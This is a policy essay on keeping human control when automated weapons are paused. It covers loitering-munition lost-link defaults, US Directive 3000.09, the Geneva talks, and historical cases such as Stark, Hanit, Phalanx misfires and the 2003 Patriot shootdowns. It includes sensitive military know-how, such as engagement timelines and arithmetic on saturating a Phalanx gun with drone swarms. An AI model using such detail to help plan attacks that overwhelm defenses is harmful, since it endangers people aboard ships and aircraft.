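### Attack unless told to stop

The choice of default is especially important for loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area, then dive onto a target and explode. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and attacks enemy radars by itself. Many newer models send video to an operator, who can call off the attack during the dive if, for example, a civilian walks into view.

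An abort function works only while the operator can reach the weapon, so designers must decide what the weapon does when it loses contact. They can have it attack only after the operator confirms the target, or have it attack unless the operator tells it to stop. Under the second rule, jamming the link also removes the operator's veto.

Suppose that jamming cuts the link at the decisive moment in 60 of every 100 attacks. Suppose also that an operator with a working link would cancel 5 of every 100 attacks in wartime, because the target was wrong, and 95 of every 100 during a pause, when only a few defensive strikes are still allowed. If losing the link is unrelated to whether the operator would cancel the attack, the results are as follows.

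| Rule | War | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only on confirmation | 38 valid attacks, no wrongful ones | 2 valid attacks, no wrongful ones |
| Attack unless told to stop | 95 valid attacks, 3 wrongful ones | 5 valid attacks, 57 wrongful ones |

An army at war could easily prefer the second rule, because it adds 57 valid attacks and only 3 wrongful ones. During a pause, the same software adds 57 wrongful attacks and only 3 valid ones. The figures are invented, but they show why a default that makes sense in battle can be disastrous during a pause.

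Several existing weapons fall between these rules. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the connection, although operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. The restraint comes partly from procedure, which an army can change much faster than an aircraft's design.

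### How jamming changed drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made the second rule more attractive. Both armies use huge numbers of small attack drones that pilots steer by live video. The link often fails in the last seconds of flight, when steering matters most, because jammers protect the target vehicles and hills or buildings block the signal as the drone descends.

Developers on both sides responded with software that takes over at that point. Once the pilot marks a target, the drone follows it to impact even if the link drops. The analyst Kateryna Bondar reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Results vary with the weather, the target and the jamming, and much of the evidence comes from developers and users who want the technology to succeed. Even half that improvement would still give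 an army at war a strong reason to use the software.

Finishing an attack on a target that a person chose is different from choosing the target. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens. Just Security reports that the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal and identify targets with onboard cameras. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone can find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. The evidence that weapons have attacked this way is weaker than the evidence that they can. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that hunted retreating forces in Libya without a data connection, but the manufacturer disputes that they were autonomous.

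By the second half of 2026, drones that finish an attack without a link to their operators had become ordinary weapons. Drones that choose their own targets also existed but were much less well documented, and the United States had not publicly acknowledged deploying an offensive weapon of that kind.

Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a long optical fiber, which radio jamming can't affect. The pilot can see the target and can pause the drone or turn it away until the moment of impact. However, the fiber adds weight, limits range and can snag or break.

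A drone that continues its mission after losing contact with its operator cannot receive an order to pause. The defender's own jamming may block the order and so prolong the attack. The delay lasts as long as the drone can fly, which is perhaps half an hour for a small quadcopter. The manufacturer of the Israeli Harop, a larger loitering munition, advertises about nine hours. Governments that agree to a pause should tell each other how long the drones they have already launched can stay in the air, so that neither mistakes a late strike for a deliberate breach.

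Both armies in Ukraine land some drones beside roads, where they wait for a vehicle to pass and use much less power than they would in flight. If software rather than a pilot decided when such a drone should attack, it would be close to a landmine that can chase people. A version of the 1907 rule would suit it well, with the drone disarming itself at a fixed time after its last contact, whether or not anyone had ordered a pause.

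### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, once had an explicit rule for lost links. The rule, in the 2012 version, applied to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed platform and its communications failed or degraded, it could not select and attack new targets by itself, but it could still finish an attack on a target that an operator had already selected.

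The 2023 version of the directive has no such sentence. Its definition of failure now includes degraded communications links, jamming and false signals. Designers still have to minimize failures, but the Department of Defense adds that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

The change has less effect than it first appears to, because a weapon that starts choosing targets when it loses its link no longer fits the definition of semi-autonomous. Unless an exemption applies, its developers need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if the need is urgent. The old text ruled out this fallback for semi-autonomous weapons, and officials now judge it case by case. This is more flexible, but an opponent can no longer tell from a public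 document whether a drone that loses its link will start choosing targets.

How closely an operator must specify a target is also unclear. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. In an example from Just Security, a swarm of drones flies toward a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. A pause would make the problem worse, because both the tanks' reported position and the decision to attack would be out of date.

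Defensive weapons face looser rules, as they would in a defense-preserving pause. A weapon is exempt from the senior reviews if an operator supervises it, it attacks objects rather than people, and it protects a crewed ship or a staffed base from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The 2012 exemption covered weapons at the base or on board the ship. The 2023 text also covers networked defense, where the weapon may be elsewhere, and separately exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

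Those additions make the exemption less useful as a guide to what should stay on. The exemption depends on a weapon's intended use and sets no limit on range, so it could cover both a gun that protects its own ship and an interceptor that protects a distant one. The interceptor looks much more like area defense to an opponent.

The exemption for uncrewed vessels also depends on a working link. An operator-supervised weapon must let a person stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the system fails. Someone on a crewed ship can walk to a switch, but if a drone boat loses its link, nobody can intervene, even though its gun may still be able to fire. Since the directive counts degraded communications as a failure, it is most naturally read as requiring such a gun to stop itself or have some other means of supervision, though it doesn't say so explicitly. A navy that expects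 uncrewed boats to defend themselves through a pause will have to decide this question explicitly.

The directive excludes mines, the weapons with the longest history of legal deadlines. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the update by early September, with a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum calls for AI systems that are controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A drone with no link does not meet that requirement, at least until it reconnects. The memorandum also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable a military AI system. A remote off switch used for pausing would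 therefore break the rule if the manufacturer could operate it, and an enemy who could trigger it could disable the force's own systems.

Congress may add its own requirements. The Senate committee's draft defense bill, which includes the fail-safe and manual-control provisions discussed earlier, would also create a repository for data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. Designers need such data to estimate how often a fallback works. But a fail-safe that returns a drone to manual control doesn't help when the control link has failed, so the bill would also need to specify what the drone does in that case.

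### The Geneva talks

Amended Protocol II is part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. In 2025, the Dutch chair of the expert group circulated drafts that borrowed from the landmine rules. The drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over these weapons and for limits on their targets, duration, area and scale of operation. They listed self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralization as ways to enforce such limits.

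Those provisions would suit a pause, but the drafts gave no equivalent of the 30-day or one-in-a-thousand figures. Governments also disagree about what control requires after launch. The United States has preferred the term "human judgment", which a commander can exercise before firing a weapon that nobody can recall. Many supporters of a treaty also want people to be able to intervene after launch. This is the central issue for a pause, because a commander who used good judgment at launch still can't stop a drone that has lost contact.

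On November 21, 2026, the convention's review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that all 128 member states had to agree and could not. The attempt failed shortly before five in the morning, after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Guardian. More than 100 states had wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year.

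The conference instead asked states to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. Since any member can block the text, strict rules on human control are unlikely to be adopted.

A time limit might have a better chance of being adopted. It would require a drone to disarm itself within a set period after its last contact with an operator, and governments could negotiate the length of that period without first agreeing on a definition of autonomy. Inspectors could test sample drones with a clock and a shielded room, which is much easier than testing whether software recognizes a civilian. Armies that rely on drones to finish attacks through jamming would resist a very short limit. They might accept half an hour, which would let most small drones complete a flight already under way but would keep a drone from waiting armed beside a road overnight.

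## Ships whose close-in guns were off, and guns that fired by mistake

A navy could lose a ship by disarming its last defense, the close-in guns and short-range missiles, whereas an army loses little if a drone waiting beside a road disarms itself after half an hour. Incoming missiles have killed sailors on ships whose last defenses were off, but close-in guns have also hit a friendly ship and a friendly aircraft.

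### From first detection to the last round

The best-known close-in weapon is Phalanx, which the US Navy first installed in 1980 on the aircraft carrier Coral Sea. It combines a six-barreled 20-millimeter cannon, two radars and a computer, and it can work without help from the rest of the ship.

A search radar scans for moving objects, and the computer tests whether each one is a threat. The test is mostly about motion: whether the object is coming toward the ship, whether its speed lies between a set minimum and maximum, and whether it could still turn enough to hit. If the object appears to be a threat, a second radar tracks it and the gun turns to aim. Once the gun is firing, the system tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). This lets the computer measure how far the shots are missing and correct the aim. It then checks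 whether the target is destroyed, and either keeps firing or looks for the next one.

This test doesn't identify the object's owner. A friendly jet flying low and fast toward the ship may look just like a missile, so the gun's mode matters a lot.

| Mode | What the gun can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | It has power but cannot fire | Change the mode before anything else can happen |
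| Manual | Search, track and recommend firing | Give the command to fire |
| Automatic | Carry out the whole sequence | Step in to stop it |

A close-in gun in manual mode works like a loitering drone that attacks only on confirmation, while in automatic mode it works like one that attacks unless told to stop. Automatic mode is less alarming in a gun than in a drone because the crew can override the gun without a radio link, and the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* gives the gun's range as only about a mile. But a burst may last a second or two, which is too short for anyone to notice a mistake and stop it.

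### The Stark, 1987

On the evening of May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American frigate Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf. An Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at it, apparently by mistake. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Phalanx gun had been in standby throughout the attack and that the crew never fired any weapon.

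The crew had been following the plane on radar for 11 minutes. Six minutes before the first impact, a sailor asked permission to send it a standard radio warning, and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons told him to wait. Two minutes later the fighter turned straight toward the ship. Nobody noticed until the officer saw the turn, at about the time the fighter launched its first missile.

He and the rest of the watch assumed the plane would fly past and were preparing to collect data for a routine report on it. Their briefers had told them that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* explains why the warning had so little effect. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and struck 40 ships, but never an American warship, and the United States regarded Iraq as practically an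 ally. The rules did not prevent the watch from acting, since Stark's orders said the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack".

The gun's mode was not the only problem. The gun's operator had gone to the bathroom about 20 minutes earlier. When an officer tried to take over the weapons console, the ship's second-in-command was sitting in the chair. A lookout mistook the first missile's light for a vessel on the surface, and a later report of an inbound missile never reached the officer who could have ordered the crew to fire.

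The gun had no chance of stopping the missiles unless someone took it out of standby, but it might have failed even in automatic mode. The missiles approached from about 30 degrees left of the bow, near the edge of the gun's arc of fire, and the ship never turned to give it a clear shot. A badly connected wire had made the gun fail one of its tests intermittently, and the crew had not fired it for calibration since March. The U.S. Naval Institute also reported that the gun was searching for targets while in standby, but that there was no indication it detected either missile.

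Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. That worry was sensible in general, but it did not apply to the Mirage, which was still about ten miles away, beyond the gun's range, when the first missile hit.

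Three days earlier, the destroyer Coontz had met a similar Iraqi jet and handled it differently. While waiting for a radio reply, the crew turned the ship so its weapons could fire at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff launchers, which scatter radar-reflecting strips to draw missiles away. The pilot never turned toward the ship. He may never have meant to, but the crew could have reversed every step a minute later.

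### The Hanit, 2006

On July 14, 2006, early in Israel's war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia fired two C-802 anti-ship missiles from the shore. One struck a merchant ship, and the other hit the stern of the Israeli corvette Hanit, killing four sailors. Hanit was well protected, with 64 short-range Barak missiles for shooting down other missiles, a Phalanx gun, decoys and jammers (U.S. Naval Institute, 2006).

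Greenberg's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* reports that an Israeli inquiry found an officer had switched off some of the defenses about an hour before the attack without telling the captain. The Jerusalem Post identified the system he switched off as the Barak. Accounts of the Phalanx are less clear.

The crew did not believe that Hezbollah had such missiles. Military intelligence said that it had passed on the information in 2003. On the morning of the attack an officer raised the possibility, but his superiors dismissed it as "imaginary and groundless". According to Greenberg's *Inquiry*, the navy first explained that it had left the automatic interception system off because the system could also engage aircraft and many Israeli planes were in the area. Captain Brindel had had a similar worry.

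One of Hanit's main radars also had a fault, which the crew did not report to the captain. Kessner (2006), in *Committee*, described a crew of about 55 trying to stay near full alert for days on a ship built for short sorties. A defense that depends on someone pressing a button gets worse as that person tires.

The inquiry concluded that the crew should have been able to stop the missile. The head of the navy, David Ben Bashat, disagreed, because two other Israeli ships had detected it and mistaken it for Israeli jets. His argument is strong for a weapon in manual mode, since an operator who believes the target is a friendly jet will not fire. It is weaker for a weapon in automatic mode, which might have fired at the missile because of how it moved, though it might also have fired at an Israeli jet that moved the same way.

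Both crews thought an attack was unlikely, and both navies were reluctant to use automatic defenses around aircraft they did not want to shoot down. A pause makes both problems worse, because sailors on watch are more likely to relax after an order to stop fighting, and patrol planes, rescue helicopters and airliners may return to the area.

### How much warning a ship gets

A missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon until it is quite close. If the ship's radar is *h* meters above the water and the missile *m* meters, the radar can first see the missile at a distance in kilometers of roughly

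4.1(√*h* + √*m*).

For a radar at 15 meters and a missile at 4 meters, that is about 24 kilometers. A missile flying at 300 meters a second covers the distance in

24,000 ÷ 300 = 80 seconds.

If the gun needs 60 seconds to restart, 20 seconds remain. The distance and restart time are illustrative, but the speed is realistic. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, put the speed of some cruise missiles used by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, at around 1,100 kilometers an hour, just over 300 meters a second.

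The gun has to be ready when the missile comes within its reach, roughly 1.5 kilometers, and the missile crosses that distance in five seconds. That leaves the watch 15 of the 20 seconds to notice the missile, decide that it is real and order the restart. Stark's watch had more than two minutes between the first launch and the first impact. One sailor spent about 45 seconds of that time arming the chaff launchers, because he had to go on deck to do it.

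| Illustrative object, first seen at 24 km | Speed | Total warning | Left after a 60-second restart | Time within the gun's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 50 m/s | 8 minutes | 7 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s | 80 seconds | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Supersonic missile | 900 m/s | 27 seconds | None; the gun is ready 33 seconds after impact | Under 2 seconds |

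A gun that is off when the pause starts is useless against the supersonic missile unless an aircraft helps the ship detect the missile. The ship would have to detect it about 69 kilometers away to give the watch the same 15 seconds to decide, and that is too far for any radar on its mast to pick up a sea-skimming missile. A navy that plans to restart its guns during a pause therefore has to keep its surveillance flights going.

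The drone allows more time, though a small one may not show up on radar at 24 kilometers. If the crew first detects it at 5 kilometers, the warning time falls to 100 seconds.

### Guns that fired at the wrong target

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, several American and British warships were shelling an island held by Iraqi troops. Iraq fired an anti-ship missile, which the British destroyer Gloucester shot down. During the engagement the battleship Missouri launched chaff. The Phalanx gun on the frigate Jarrett, two to three miles away, was in automatic mode and fired a quick burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit Missouri, according to the US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. One went through a bulkhead and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

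The Department of Defense said the gun had malfunctioned but did not explain how. Because it was in automatic mode, nobody could stop the error before the gun fired. The incident also shows that when ships sail in a group, chaff fired to defend one ship can set off another ship's gun, because chaff is designed to look like a target on radar.

The other well-known mistake began with a human order. On June 4, 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, an American A-6 attack jet was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri. The ship's Phalanx locked onto the plane instead and shot it down. Both crew members ejected, and the Japanese sailors rescued them. Newdick's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (2021) notes that suspicion first fell on a mechanical failure. Japanese investigators instead blamed the gunnery officer, who had ordered the gun to fire before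 confirming where the plane was. They also faulted the captain for missing the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). Requiring a person's permission to fire does little good if that person has not checked what the gun is aiming at.

Newer versions of Phalanx help with that check. *Last line of defense*, from the gun's manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations and an infrared sensor that let operators track and visually identify a target before engaging it. This would have been useful on Yugiri, in clear weather and with time to look, but it is much less useful in the five seconds a subsonic missile spends within range.

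Nobody died in these two accidents, while 41 people died on Stark and Hanit. Four incidents are too few to show that leaving the guns on is far safer, and there is no count of the uneventful days that ships spent in each mode. Both accidents also involved allies, and the American president accepted Japan's apology for the A-6. An opponent might not accept an apology if the same gun shot down its plane on the second day of a pause.

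### The Red Sea since 2023

The Houthis began attacking ships in and around the Red Sea in late 2023, which gave Western navies their longest experience of missile and drone defense in decades. That December, the American destroyer Carney shot down a swarm of drones (Ziezulewicz, 2023, *USS Carney takes out drone swarm in the Red Sea*). Most American interceptions happened well away from the ships.

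On January 30, 2024, a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it. Officials told Bertrand that earlier missiles had come no closer than about eight miles (*US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, 2024). At 300 meters a second, the missile was about five seconds from the ship. A defense official would not say why the longer-range weapons had not stopped it (Military Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024).

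The episode is good evidence for leaving the gun ready, since no crew could have restarted one in five seconds. It is weaker evidence for relying on the gun alone, because Gravely's other defenses had stopped the missiles in the earlier attacks long before the gun was needed. If a pause leaves only the guns on, every stray missile will get as close as the one in this episode did.

More recent fighting has not settled how well the guns perform. The destroyer Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its 2026 deployment, which included combat against Iran (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*). A destroyer has several weapons that can do this, so the total can't be attributed to its close-in gun. The US Navy seems to want more short-range firepower. *Navy Destroyer Packs New 'Piggy-Backed' Point Defense System* (Trevithick,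 2026) describes a new destroyer mount that pairs a 30-millimeter cannon with a heavy machine gun and is meant especially for drones.

### Whether the guns should stay on

Of a warship's lethal weapons, the short-range gun has the strongest case for staying on during a pause. It poses little threat to a distant opponent, and it fires late, when there is good evidence about the target. If a wrong shot could restart the war, firing may require 90 percent confidence that an object is a missile. An operator can seldom be that sure about a blip 100 kilometers away, but there are few innocent explanations for an object a mile off, a few meters above the water and heading for the ship at 300 meters a second. Chaff is even less threatening, and the U.S. Naval Institute thought it might have protected Stark even if the crew had launched it very late. But ships close together should coordinate chaff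 with their guns, given what happened to Missouri.

Drone swarms weaken the case because they can overwhelm a gun. General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2017) lists a magazine of 1,550 rounds and firing rates of 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute, enough for 21 to 31 seconds of fire. Suppose each drone takes five seconds to engage, including two seconds of firing at the higher rate. If drones flying at 50 meters a second spend 30 seconds within reach, the gun can stop six that arrive together, and the seventh hits the ship. After ten drones, the magazine is nearly empty. The gun could stop only one of two subsonic missiles that arrived together, but it would have had time to stop both of the missiles fired at Stark, which came 20 to 30 seconds apart.

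The gun is therefore mainly a defense against accidents. A swarm is hard to mistake for an accident, unless its drones took off before the pause began. A ship that detects a swarm needs authority to turn its longer-range defenses back on, and someone has to decide in advance who can give that order.

Low-flying friendly aircraft are a more common problem, and longer-range weapons put them at greater risk. Patriot missiles killed allied aircrew in Iraq in 2003, and in December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down one of its own navy's jets. The officer overseeing the battle did not order a halt for almost five minutes after the first report, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A close-in gun has a short range, so it endangers far fewer aircraft, but helicopters and patrol planes fly within a mile of warships.

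The simplest remedy is to use the gun's speed test. During a pause, the gun could fire automatically at anything approaching faster than, for example, 250 meters a second, and need an operator's permission to fire at anything slower. It would still fire automatically at missiles flying at 300 meters a second. The A-6 near Yugiri was flying at about 175 meters a second, so the gun would have needed permission to fire at it, although the gunnery officer could still have given that permission by mistake. The operator would usually have time to look at a slow drone through the camera. A jet-powered drone flying at 150 meters a second is harder to handle because it would be within the gun's range for only ten seconds, so the operator would have to identify it before it came within range.

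Fighters can fly faster than 250 meters a second at low altitude, so both fleets would also have to agree on how far their aircraft must stay from the other's ships. If the limit were three miles, a pilot who strayed across it at that speed would have about 13 seconds to turn away before coming within range of the guns.

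## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003: a pause and a faulty restart

Pilots can avoid a warship's close-in gun by staying a few miles away, but over a battlefield they often can't avoid Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, which can hit targets tens of miles from its launchers. During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets ten days apart, killing three airmen. Commanders paused the launchers after the first accident, and the second happened when an officer ended the pause. This is the closest wartime example of what can go wrong when people pause an automated defense and then restart it.

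### How Patriot classifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers work. A computer turns the radar's signals into tracks, which are running records of each object's position, height and speed. It compares each track with the usual flight patterns of aircraft, ballistic missiles and other threats, including anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. For a ballistic missile, the computer also predicts where it will hit, so that the crew can ignore one that will land harmlessly.

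The battery can also send an object a coded radio query. Friendly aircraft carry an IFF ("identification friend or foe") device that answers automatically. Missiles don't carry one, so an object that doesn't answer looks more like a missile.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot then fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot later that decade, thought the logic suited Safeguard because commanders in a nuclear war would accept a high risk of mistakes. But Patriot covers a lower and much more crowded part of the sky.

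When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to work through every step. The Army was confident in the mode after the war, although congressional investigators later found that Patriot had stopped no more than four of 47 Scuds.

### The Tornado and the F-16

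Shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23, two British Tornado bombers were returning to their base in Kuwait. One had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the board of inquiry's finding that the Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it, got no answer, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defense.

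The board found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, when they should have reflected what Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit, so the aircrew didn't know they needed to follow the procedure for returning without IFF. The battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted IFF signal, so it could check only the encrypted one. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a neighboring battery's radio and had a poor picture of the airspace. If the battery crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

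US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the IFF failure. Its investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an F-16 pilot who complained that Patriot crews had been "locking us up on a regular basis" and was glad they now had one fewer radar. A paused force that keeps such radars on should expect an opponent's pilots to fire at them, since a Patriot radar could provoke even an allied pilot into firing.

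### What standby left running

Hawley writes that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders had the batteries put their launchers in standby. They apparently wanted a "second look" at each target before Patriot could fire. The radars kept searching, the computers kept classifying tracks, and the system could stay in automatic mode.

| | Launchers in standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Patriot cannot fire | Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it |
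| Automatic mode | Patriot cannot fire | Patriot fires unless an operator stops it |

The two modes have the same result in standby. A crew could therefore spend days in automatic mode and see no effect until someone made the launchers ready. In this way, the setting resembled a hidden failure in an aircraft's backup system.

Reports differ on how much changed after the Tornado was shot down. *Blue On Blue* (2004), an investigation by Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had been embedded with a Patriot battalion, says that the rules of engagement did not visibly change and that battalions could still launch without higher approval. Both accounts may be right, since putting a launcher in standby adds a step before firing but doesn't change who may order a shot.

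The pause also did not fix the false tracks. In the weeks before the invasion, Riggs had seen missile symbols appear on the battalion's screens when Iraq had fired nothing. Once, an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, burst into the operations center shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had already seen similar false tracks, but according to an internal Army report, nobody had told Patriot units in Kuwait.

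*Machine Failing* gives a likely cause. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine to produce a false ballistic missile track.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Just after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a bombing raid. He passed near Karbala, where American troops were fighting their way toward Baghdad. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its battalion's command center. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front reported one too and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

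The tactical director, the officer running the battle from the command center, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director wanted only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer had already classified the track as one. Only the standby setting had kept Patriot from firing, so once a launcher was ready, the system fired two interceptors without any further order. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

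White saw two flashes below and tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his plane in less than ten seconds. The screens in the control station indicated that the crew had destroyed a ballistic missile, and the soldiers were euphoric.

Investigators and reporters disagree about what the command center ordered. The Washington Post says it ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary more fully. According to that summary, the center ordered the battery "to launch status", and someone violated the procedures for obtaining that status. This wording fits Hawley's account better because it separates reaching launch status from launching.

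The accounts also disagree about what the radars detected. Central Command said that the crews had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley says that interference had created a false track and that the jet happened to be nearby. The interceptors were PAC-3s, a newer type that switches on its own radar seeker near the end of its flight. According to Hawley, the seeker searched for a missile, found none and locked onto the F/A-18. Riggs's sources support his account, saying that the command center's screen had shown both a missile and a separate unidentified object. The question will probably stay open, because none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

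If Hawley is right, the agreement between the batteries was weak evidence of a real missile, because interference between radars can put the same false missile on several screens at once. Shared faults can likewise make an airliner's spare autopilots fail together.

### Supervisors with too little to do

Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there was enough evidence to abort the interceptors in flight. Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. These accounts may both be true if senior officers declined to follow the board's recommendation. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight, and the timing supports him, since the crew had less than ten seconds to find out that the missile on their screens did not exist.

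In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defense center asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley replied that people are very poor at this kind of work. A person who only watches a machine do a job slowly loses track of the situation and eventually loses the skill to take over. The problem gets worse when the machine works well, because a crew that has never seen it make a mistake stops checking it. The pilots of Air France 447 faced a similar problem when their autopilot disconnected.

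The Army had made Patriot harder to supervise than it needed to be. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley describes a culture that stressed reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but that information never reached the training courses. Soldiers practiced routines until they could do them quickly, and the Army often gave key posts to inexperienced people. Hawley had described the general dangers in a 1992 working paper, and an investigator who read it 12 years later said Hawley had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

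*Machine Failing* argues that better crews probably wouldn't have made much difference, because they had so little time and such poor information. It attributes the accidents to how the Army buys software: soldiers test a system only when it is nearly finished and too expensive to redesign. Hawley also traces the accidents to decisions that designers made years earlier.

But Riggs describes two occasions when crews stopped a mistake. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed the other F/A-18 in White's pair as a ballistic missile. The officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time, and they checked the flight data and held their fire. The next day, the battery that had shot White down lost contact with the command center while its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Its officers had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and did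 not fire.

These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but they suggest that crews can intervene if they have time and know how the system fails. The second is also alarming, because if one of those 15 missiles had been real, the crew would probably have let it through. They had trusted the screen too much before the accident and had no good way to decide when to trust it afterward.

### A safer way to restart

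The standby order was reasonable because it gave officers time to look at a target, but it had the side effect of making the same action both ready the launchers and fire them. An officer who wanted the launchers ready as a precaution had no safe way to prepare them.

The simplest repair would be to make standby also switch the battery to semi-automatic mode. Making the launchers ready would then only prepare them, and an operator would have to authorize the shot separately. Commanders who wanted automatic mode back would have to select it again. Before any launcher became ready, the software could also show which tracks Patriot would attack immediately.

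Someone should also check the target again. Patriot's operators could press a tab to see more data, including whether an object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs reports that on April 2 the interceptors launched before anyone could do this. The check might not have exposed a false track that appeared to move at a missile's speed, but the other battery examined its data and did not fire.

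Each of these steps takes time. Iraqi missiles flew at up to three times the speed of sound, or about a kilometer a second, so one could come ten kilometers closer during a ten-second check. A crew may have time for that if it detects the missile early, but not if the missile is already close. A navy or army would therefore do better to make these checks when the pause begins, while nothing is in the air, than to leave them all until restart.

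### The missiles were real

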